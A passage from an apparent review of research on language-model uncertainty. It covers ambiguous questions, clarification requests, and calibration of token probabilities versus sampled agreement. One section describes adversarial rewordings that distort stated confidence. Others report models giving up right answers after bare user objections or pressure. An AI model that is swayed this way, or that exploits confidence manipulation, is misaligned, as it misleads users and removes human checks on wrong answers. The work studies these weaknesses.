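The proof covers only methods that use the distribution of answers alone. The wording of a question often shows that several answers are acceptable, as in "name one princess", and a model's stated confidence or internal activations could reflect this, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

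### Tests with known answer distributions

To test their argument, Tomov and colleagues took questions with several answers from two datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each one to ask for a single answer. They estimated the true distribution of answers from the number of Wikipedia passages that stated each answer. This gave 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, treating each question as having one right answer.

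They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range over the six models, except in the last row, which has one result for the three pretrained models together and one for the three instruction-tuned ones:

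| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of 30 samples, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by relevance | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Effect of suggesting an answer in the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
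| Small neural network as probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Most methods performed close to chance on MAQA. Results on AmbigQA were slightly better, probably because many of its questions have one dominant answer.

The proof leaves open whether a language model's internal activations contain information about its epistemic uncertainty. Researchers tested this with probes, which are small models trained to predict that uncertainty from the activations just before the language model starts to answer. The probes did slightly better than most other methods on MAQA, but still poorly. They did somewhat better at the easier task of separating high from low epistemic uncertainty, where their AUROC for the pretrained models was 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.64 to 0.71 on the other two datasets. The probes could therefore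 extract some of this information from the activations.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. From Gemma 3 1B to Gemma 3 27B, the score for entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often don't know any of the right answers and guess widely, so high entropy still indicates ignorance. Larger models know more of the answers, so high entropy more often means they have spread their probability correctly. On the most ambiguous questions, some methods ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty in reverse order.

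After instruction tuning, by contrast, models usually gave the same answer every time, even to questions with several right answers. Their entropy was therefore near zero on most questions and gave little information about any of them.

However, a model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but Tomov and colleagues' definition gives it an epistemic uncertainty of nearly 0.9 nats because it never says "Anna". That omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants a right answer. The target also relies on Wikipedia counts. Counts from two other collections of text gave similar results, but nobody has shown that a well-trained model should reproduce these frequencies. A near-random score here doesn't mean that a method fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

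Comparing a model's answers with those of other models may also help identify wrong ones. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that when a model's own answers hardly varied, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. This difference shrank as the model's own answers varied more, so the comparison helps least on questions where agreement among those answers is hardest to interpret.

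### One topic, three questions

Goloburda and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the instruction-tuned versions of the same three models. They built 539 sets of three questions, also starting from MAQA. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that is unclear because it lacks a necessary detail. GPT-5 wrote the questions and people checked them.

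For example, one question with a single right answer is which club was first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup. The unclear version replaces the names with "all three of those tournaments". Keeping the topic and answer format similar makes it less likely that something other than the ambiguity explains the results.

The models got 65% to 69% of the questions with one right answer correct, and 71% to 77% of those with several. Goloburda and colleagues then compared 20 confidence measures by discarding the least confident answers first and tracking the accuracy of the rest. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding every wrong answer first. Like AUROC, it depends only on the ranking. Three of the measures gave these results:

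| Model | Confidence measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer probability | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| | Entropy of samples | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| | Entropy of samples | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
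| Qwen2.5 14B | Answer probability | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| | Entropy of samples | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Having several right answers hurt confidence estimates much less here than in Tomov and colleagues' experiment. Answer probability and entropy performed about the same for Llama and Qwen, but worse for Gemma. The main reason is probably that the target here was giving a right answer rather than matching a distribution. The tuned models also tend to repeat one answer, which may help by keeping their samples from spreading over the valid alternatives.

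Stated confidence shows the opposite pattern. It became less useful for all three models when several answers were right, but it held up well when Goloburda and colleagues mixed in unclear questions. For Qwen, it was the best of the 20 measures on that mix. They count a response to an unclear question as right only if the model asks for clarification or declines to answer. The models almost never did either, so nearly all their responses to unclear questions counted as wrong. A measure's score therefore depends heavily on whether confidence is lower on unclear questions than on clear ones, and Qwen's stated confidence was evidently lower on the unclear ones.

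No measure was best for every model and every kind of question, so a developer who doesn't know what users will ask can't choose a suitable one in advance.

### Does detecting ambiguity help predict errors?

If entropy means different things on clear and ambiguous questions, it should help to know which kind of question the model is answering. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a detector to estimate the probability $\hat{a}$ that a question is ambiguous, and trained two error predictors, $E_u$ for unambiguous questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones. They combined the two predictions in proportion:

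$$\text{predicted error} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for one or more uncertainty scores for the model's answer. As an alternative to the detector, the researchers used the ambiguity labels that came with the data. For Qwen3 14B, the PRR was:

| Dataset | Uncertainty score | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Entropy of samples | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
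| | All six scores | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | Entropy of samples | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| | Effect of suggested answers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| | All six scores | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The detector improved every row, but knowledge of ambiguity can't explain all of the gains. On TriviaQA, the detector raised the PRR for the effect of suggested answers from 0.20 to 0.57, while yes-or-no ambiguity labels made no difference. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a label, but a gain this large more likely arises because the detector also uses other signs of error, such as the number of different answers among the samples. When the error predictor already had all six scores, the detector added only 0.01 or 0.02.

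The detector was also not very good at identifying ambiguous questions. Its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. One question was about how many levels Pac-Man has, which could mean all 256 or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted chance of error was 74% from entropy alone, and an alternative method that adjusts for ambiguity reduced it to 0%. Yet the detector gave this question only a 53% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

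The TriviaQA labels may be unreliable too, since another language model supplied them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions at about 16%. But Qwen3 14B got 75.9% of the clear questions right, 67.5% of the ambiguous ones and 71.9% overall, which means nearly half the questions must have been labelled ambiguous. They also chose settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they reported results, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. Detecting ambiguity seems to help, but by less than the largest gains suggest.

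### Asking which reading the user meant

A system can ask the user what they meant instead of expressing all its uncertainty in one number. Asking can settle the *Jungle Book* question, but it can't help with the *Frozen* one, where any further detail is irrelevant.

Clarifications also offer a way to find out where uncertainty comes from. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, build on a formula that splits the entropy $H$ of a model's answers $Y$ into a part that clarifications $C$ would remove and a remainder:

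$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, c)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model is asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* and assigns equal probability to the 1967 and 2016 films. For 1967, it puts all its probability on the correct name, but for 2016 it splits evenly between two others. Its answers therefore have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for an entropy of 1.04 nats. If the user specifies the 1967 film, entropy falls to zero. If they specify the 2016 film, it falls to 0.69. The average entropy after the user specifies a film is 0.35 nats, so uncertainty about which film they mean accounts for the other 0.69.

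This avoids the impossibility result because it uses the model's answers to the clarified questions as well as to the original one. Lee and colleagues also divide the uncertainty that clarification removes among the ambiguous phrases, so that a system can ask about the phrase that matters most. But the uncertainty left after clarification still combines the model's ignorance with any remaining variety in the right answers.

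Tang and colleagues argue that whether a model should request clarification depends on its knowledge as well as on the question. A model whose knowledge includes only the 2016 film can't offer another answer. Under their rule, the model declines if its knowledge includes no valid answer, answers if it includes one, and requests clarification if it includes two or more. To estimate the number of valid answers, they have the model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and answer each new question several times. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it.

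In tests on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, this method identified answers within the model's knowledge more accurately than competing methods in 7 of 12 model-dataset combinations. In most cases, it was also better than direct instructions at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. A factual error that the model repeats consistently would still pass the check.

### Do models ask?

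Models rarely ask for clarification unless someone tells them to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten older models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of this success reflects a general tendency to say yes. When given only the question, the same models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions.

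Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved passages. The passages improved accuracy but generally didn't help models recognize ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that the question is answerable. Retrieved text has a similar effect on how often models decline to answer.

Goloburda and colleagues found similarly low rates on their unclear questions, where Llama asked for clarification or declined 3.5% of the time, Qwen 0.7% and Gemma never. But their prompt told the models to give only the answer, in one short sentence, which discourages asking. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people working together on a building task also rarely asked about ambiguous references, while language models sometimes did.

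Newer models do ask clarifying questions when their instructions offer that option, but they often fail to benefit. In *FinInteract*, agents could search company filings and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. Their questions usually addressed the right kind of ambiguity, but GPT-5 got only 20.2% of the answers right. Qwen3.5 35B got 28.9%, the highest score among the models that Wang and colleagues tested on all 173 questions. When the researchers stated the intended reading outright, GPT-5 got 95.4% and Qwen3.5 35B got 91.9%.

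Asking more questions didn't close this gap. Being able to ask was no better than searching alone for 11 of 16 models, and requiring GPT-5 to ask four rounds of questions cut its accuracy to 1.5%. Accuracy without clarification is low partly because Wang and colleagues removed questions whose intended reading a model could easily guess, but that doesn't explain why the agents did so badly after asking. An agent's confidence should often stay low even after it has asked a sensible question and received a reply.

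Telling the agent which kinds of ambiguity to look for worked better. In a smaller trial, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 34% to 46%.

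## Can a crafted input mislead a model about its own reliability?

A crafted input can mislead a model about its own reliability, at least for the small and older models that researchers have tested most. Altered prompts lowered their stated confidence, and persuasive messages left them overconfident in wrong answers. There is little evidence on the frontier models of 2026.

Average calibration results say little about such inputs. Even a well-calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong. Someone who wants the model to fail can search for these cases. Suppose each rewording of a question has an independent 5% chance of producing a confident wrong answer. The chance that at least one of 20 rewordings works is

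$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A test that uses one wording per question would find a failure rate of only 5%. If $c(x)$ is the model's confidence on question $x$ and $a(x)$ its chance of being right, the two kinds of overconfidence are

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[c(x)-a(x)\bigr], \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{x' \in S(x)}\bigl(c(x')-a(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $S(x)$ contains the question and every altered version that the attacker may use. The first can be zero while the second is large.

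### Ambiguity built to deceive

*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice ambiguity when small changes in wording create or remove it. The researchers started with 40 ambiguous sentences, such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, but replacing it with "book" leaves only one, because people don't use books to see. Changes like these produced 1,529 sentences, 671 of them ambiguous.

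The researchers asked four models of about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous. The table shows how often they were right, by the source of the ambiguity:

| Model | Sentence structure | Word meaning | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 49% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 41% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 46% | 36% | 70% |
| Gemma 7B | 53% | 27% | 25% |

About half of the sentences in the first column are ambiguous, so a model that always answered yes would score 51%. Gemma almost always answered yes, which explains its 53% there and its low scores on the other two sets, where most sentences are clear. The other three models scored lower on sentence structure than they would have by always answering yes, so a bias toward yes can't fully explain their errors. Most models had the most trouble with substitutions that removed the ambiguity.

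The models' internal states seemed to hold more information than their answers. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes on 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and probes on the activations at the last noun separated ambiguous from clear sentences with at least 90% accuracy. But the last noun usually determines whether the sentence is ambiguous, so the probes may have learned which objects people can see with rather than a general sign of ambiguity. Probes on the first noun or verb got 60% to 70%, even though the model had not yet processed the last noun at that point. Some of the probes' accuracy must therefore come from something else, such as unequal numbers of ambiguous and clear sentences.

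The experiment didn't measure confidence. But a model that misses one of two readings can't allow for the chance that the user meant the missed one, so it will tend to be overconfident in its answer.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered prompts specifically to lower a model's stated confidence. They tested mainly Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with smaller checks on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o.

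One kind of attack lowered Llama 3 8B's average confidence by nearly 30 percentage points in the worst case, and by 10 points on average over 12 combinations of question set and prompting method. It lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence by less than 2 points on average. Two other attacks lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 5 and 7 points on average, and changed 13% and 25% of the answers it had originally got right. In some tests of Llama 3 8B, every originally right answer changed.

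Common defenses mostly failed. Those that modified each prompt before the model received it did little to reduce the attack's effect, and they also shifted the model's confidence on harmless prompts. Filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of them.

These attacks tended to make the models underconfident. If a system sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person, lowering confidence in a right answer from 90% to 70% creates needless work, but the answer gets checked. Raising confidence in a wrong answer is more dangerous because it can remove that check. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test this. They consider it possible, but say there is less room to raise the models' confidence because it is already high.

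An attacker could also cause overconfidence by lowering a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence. Obadinma and Zhu found signs of this when they tested sentences that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge the sentiment of movie reviews. The alterations reduced accuracy, but average confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu interpret the small change as robustness, but it is a calibration failure because confidence should fall along with accuracy.

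### Advice that agrees or disagrees

A user can also put pressure on a model during a conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared how models revise their confidence with how they should. The main model tested, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities by choosing between two numbers. A second message then gave it the answer and accuracy of another model, which the researchers had invented and so could give any answer and accuracy they chose.

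They varied whether the advice agreed, disagreed or was blank, its stated accuracy (from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points), and whether Gemma could see its own first answer. Gemma answered every question in all 36 resulting conditions. They measured token-level confidence, after rescaling it to match accuracy more closely on questions without advice.

Bayes' rule gives the right response to advice. If Gemma has confidence $p$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, its confidence should become

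$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

This is above 50% whenever $p$ is greater than $a$, so Gemma should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, it switched far more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
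| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most telling because an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is only guessing. The researchers told Gemma this, but the advice still changed most answers in which Gemma had less than 77% confidence. Uninformative advice can therefore make a model abandon an answer that is probably right.

Across all accuracy levels, Gemma revised its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have after disagreement, but only 1.10 times as much after agreement. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%, and it should keep its answer. A revision 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

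Showing Gemma its own first answer, by contrast, raised its confidence by 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. It also cut the rate at which Gemma switched answers after disagreement from 85.0% to 39.2%. The effect on switching disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own.

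The next table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

In an ordinary chat the first answer is visible, so the two biases partly offset each other. The resulting accuracy is fragile because it depends on the relative strength of the biases. Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction to disagreement in GPT-4o. For o1-preview, they could confirm only that it switched less when it saw its own answer, because they had no access to its token probabilities.

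### Confidence in wrong answers after persuasion

The ideal in that experiment is what a rational reader would believe, not how often the answers were right. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* compares confidence with accuracy directly. Three open-weight models answered a question and then received a message, picked at random from a set of persuasive ones, that urged them to change their answer. On TriviaQA, ECE rose for every model and every signal:

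| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After | Qwen2.5 7B: before | After | Gemma 2 9B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| P(True) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

A few signals improved slightly on the other two question sets, but most got worse there too.

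The researchers traced Llama's increase in the first row to overconfidence. On average across three question sets, Llama had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its answer probability rose after the message. This is the best direct evidence that pressure from a user can raise confidence in wrong answers.

Scoring all turns of the conversations together hid much of the miscalibration. Llama's ECE for answer probability was 0.09 across all turns but 0.26 for the second turn alone.

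The persuasive conversation that changed the model's answer also seems to inflate the probability of the new answer. When the researchers computed the probability of each answer given only the original question, Llama's second-turn ECE was 0.08, about the same as on the first turn.

### An objection without an argument

Persuasive messages mix an objection with reasons or a rival answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated these parts. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways:

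| The user's second message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| Agreement | 8 | 2 | 57% |
| Objection with no alternative | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| Wrong answer, no objection | 77 | 1 | 22% |
| Objection with a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | 45% |
| Objection with the right answer | 15 | 65 | 85% |

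An objection such as "I think that's wrong" contains no evidence about the question, but it made the model change 60% of its right answers to wrong ones and correct only 15% of its wrong ones. Challenging this model is therefore a poor way to check its answers. The effect varied widely between models. On the same questions, Phi-4 lost only 8 right answers after an objection that suggested a wrong answer, while Llama 3 8B lost 56.

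Tran also measured what an objection with a wrong answer did to Qwen's confidence:

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Persuasion lowered stated confidence from 28% to 10% and accuracy from 59% to 44%. Tran had predicted before the experiment that stated confidence would rise. The lower ECE is little improvement, since stated confidence was still more than 30 points too low. Answer probability showed the more dangerous pattern, rising by 2 points on average as accuracy fell and becoming much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

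P(True) did best. When Qwen gave up a right answer for a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 85 points, so it would have exposed most of these changes. But it may not be dependable, because its calibration worsened for the same model and dataset in the experiments with persuasive messages. The two sets of experiments used different messages and grading, and Tran describes most of the study's results as exploratory.

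### Newer models

Newer models can also change their answers when a user challenges them. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that a single "Are you sure?" often made Claude replace its recommended price with one the user had suggested, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. The study did not measure the models' confidence in their recommendations.

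Some newer models give unreliable signals about their own answers even without a crafted input. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. For most of them, the decision was weakly related to whether the answer was right. For DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and a Qwen reasoning model, it was not a useful guide to whether the answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw its right answers and keep its wrong ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen model kept at least 95% of their wrong answers.

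## Do token probabilities hold up better than stated confidence?

Token probabilities sometimes hold up better than stated confidence, but much depends on how researchers combine them into one number. They did better than stated confidence on long answers scored piece by piece. Both were badly calibrated on science questions that needed long reasoning, where only agreement between repeated answers held up.

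### Length bias

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added token. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.95, the answer has

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

whether or not it is right. A system that accepted only answers with a probability above 0.5 would reject every such answer of 14 tokens or more. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, conclude that this product is unsuitable as a confidence for long reasoning.

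Averaging over the tokens, here by taking the twentieth root, fixes this but gives every token the same weight. Suppose an answer has 19 tokens of routine wording, each with probability 0.99, and one token with probability 0.30 for the name the user asked for. The average is 0.93. With 199 tokens of routine wording, it rises to 0.98, although the name's probability is still 0.30.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that averaging can hide an error almost completely. They studied models that copy a string of zeros and ones, and scored each string by its log-perplexity:

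$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct bit at position $k$, so a log-perplexity of 0 means complete certainty in the correct string. If a model can copy some endless string, cut off at any length, with complete certainty, then it copies some other strings wrongly, and their log-perplexity also approaches 0 as they get longer. The proof covers models that always choose the most likely token and use common ways of encoding position.

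The test strings were a row of zeros and the same row with a one at the end. The longer the row, the less the final bit influences the model's predictions, so the model tends to write zeros throughout. If it gives the correct final bit a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6, but over 1,000 bits this adds less than 0.005 to the average penalty per bit. Gemma 3 4B followed the predicted trend, with some noise. The score measures the probability of the correct string rather than of the model's own answer, but the model would also assign a probability near 1 to the wrong string it writes.

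### Lengthening the reasoning without adding information

Length can also make a poor signal look useful, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on four sets of questions. The median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the set. The researchers then measured how well several signals separated right from wrong responses, first among all responses and then only among those of similar length:

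| Signal | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty summed over tokens (TokUR) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Entropy of ten sampled answers | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Before the researchers controlled for length, counting tokens did about as well as most of the other signals. The average log-probability did only slightly worse with that control and nearly matched the entropy of ten samples, which requires generating ten times as many answers. The researchers' own method, U-Lens, combines the average entropy of the model's token predictions with a measure of its internal activations. They didn't test stated percentages or measure calibration.

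In a second experiment, Braun and colleagues changed the length directly. They gave 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, to Gemma 4 and recorded its answers without reasoning. They then filled the reasoning section with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and kept the same answer after it. At every length, they checked that the model still preferred this answer. The counting contained no information about the question, so a good measure of confidence should have stayed the same.

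Summed scores indicated more uncertainty as the counting grew, while averaged scores drifted toward the value for the counting tokens, which are easy to predict. For example, if the answer is one token with a probability of 0.60 and there are 1,000 counting tokens with a probability of 0.999 each, the product is 0.22 and the geometric mean is 0.998, both far from 0.60.

The probability of the first generated token barely moved, but its AUROC in the main experiment was 0.53, close to chance, so its stability is of little use. The activation part of U-Lens shifted modestly and then leveled off. Braun and colleagues left P(True) and sampled answers out of the padding test, so we can't tell from it whether those signals resist padding any better. Averages over real reasoning should also drift less than averages over counting, because reasoning is less predictable.

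### Confidence late in a long answer

Scoring a response in pieces avoids averaging over the whole of it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* does this with SALT, a benchmark of tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer. The six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a Python function and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. A program marks each matrix entry or DNA letter separately. The researchers tested more than 50 models, from versions of Qwen with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

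As answers went on, accuracy fell and the ECE of token probabilities rose from about 0.2 to above 0.5. The ECE most likely rose because the probabilities stayed high while more of the answer was wrong.

Errors early in an answer tend to cause more errors later. When 15% of the earlier pieces were wrong, the models got the next one right only about half the time. To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered earlier letters in the DNA task and had the model write a later letter again. Introducing errors lowered accuracy at least twice as much as correcting errors raised it. Token probabilities are a poor way to detect this loss of accuracy, because each one is conditional on the text so far, including any mistakes. A model can assign a high probability to a token that follows from what it has written, even when what it has written is wrong.

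Some of the rise in ECE may come from the strict scoring, which counts a piece as right only if it is in the right position. A model that skips one DNA letter and copies the rest perfectly will have most of the later letters marked wrong, even though there is no reason to expect its token probabilities to fall. When the researchers realigned the answers to allow for skipped pieces, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict scoring for their main results because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error.

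Over whole answers, token-based scores beat both stated confidence and P(True) on ECE and AUROC. However, the researchers had converted many of the token-based scores into probabilities using other answers whose correctness they knew, so the ECE result doesn't establish that raw token probabilities are better calibrated than raw stated percentages. The position-by-position results leave out stated confidence, so they don't show whether it deteriorates in the same way.

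The token-based scores weren't good at finding errors within a single answer, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. They did better at ranking whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. The best score for ranking was the summed log-probability, which ranks pieces exactly as the product of the token probabilities does. Each piece is short, so length bias is probably small.

Reasoning models had a lower ECE than comparable models without reasoning, but only because they were more accurate. Their confidence separated right pieces from wrong ones less well.

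### Four signals on the same science answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of confidence signals as questions get harder. It covers 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on seven sets of science and math questions. The easiest questions needed only recall, while the hardest, from GPQA and SciBench, needed several steps that built on one another. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on a set of simple math problems to 2,403 on GPQA.

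The researchers computed four signals from the same stored responses, so differences between signals can't come from differences between answers:

| Signal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Mostly a few high values, unrelated to accuracy in instruction-tuned models |
| P(True) | Close to 1 for many models, whether the answer was right or wrong |
| Product of token confidences | Close to 0 for long answers, whether right or wrong |
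| Agreement between ten answers | Well calibrated across model families and question types |

Stated confidence did slightly better in reasoning models, most clearly in OpenAI's gpt-oss models on GPQA and SciBench. The refined product in the third row first groups alternative tokens by whether they would change the meaning, but it still shrank toward zero. This doesn't contradict the SALT results, because SALT scores pieces of a few tokens, while Müller and colleagues multiplied probabilities over entire responses.

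A separate experiment helps explain why P(True) failed. Models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, which removes length bias, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. So did the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some probability on the alternatives. P(True) is also the probability of a single token, so this concentration affects it directly.

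Müller and colleagues distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence. If a model is right 80% of the time when it gives 95% confidence and 60% of the time when it gives 80%, one can adjust its figures to match its accuracy. But if it gives 99% for every answer, no adjustment can show which answers are more likely to be right.

The evidence for agreement between samples has limits too. On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the ten samples only had to agree on a yes or a no. On the other sets, they had to agree on a number. Grouping equivalent answers is much harder in open-ended writing. The researchers also measured calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even for a signal that was always 20 points too high. Their calibration plots are better evidence and also favor agreement.

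### Agreement when the context is missing

Agreement held up less well when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked GPT-4o mini 400 questions from SQuAD. He shortened each question's passage from the end in steps until nothing was left, and sampled ten answers at each step. He measured confidence as the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. The model never stated a confidence, so the results apply only to sampling-based confidence.

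Van Buuren examined 148 questions that depended on the passage, selected so that all ten answers to each agreed and were correct when the model had the full passage. Without the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05, but confidence, measured as the share of answers that matched the most common one, fell only to an average of 0.52. This left the model overconfident by 47 percentage points.

The entropy of the ten answers followed accuracy better. Entropy takes account of all the answers, while the top share ignores how the rest are divided. If five samples agree and the other five all give a second answer, the top share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the other five are all different, the top share is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.50. Van Buuren measured how much of the variation in accuracy each signal explained:

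| Questions | Part of passage kept | Top share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| All 400 | 50% | 19% | 24% |
| 148 passage-dependent | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| 148 passage-dependent | 50% | 31% | 36% |

Entropy performed best in every row, but it left at least 64% of the variation unexplained. It also isn't a probability, so it has to be converted before it can show how often the model will be right. Its advantage is limited to missing information, because entropy can be legitimately high when a question has several right answers.

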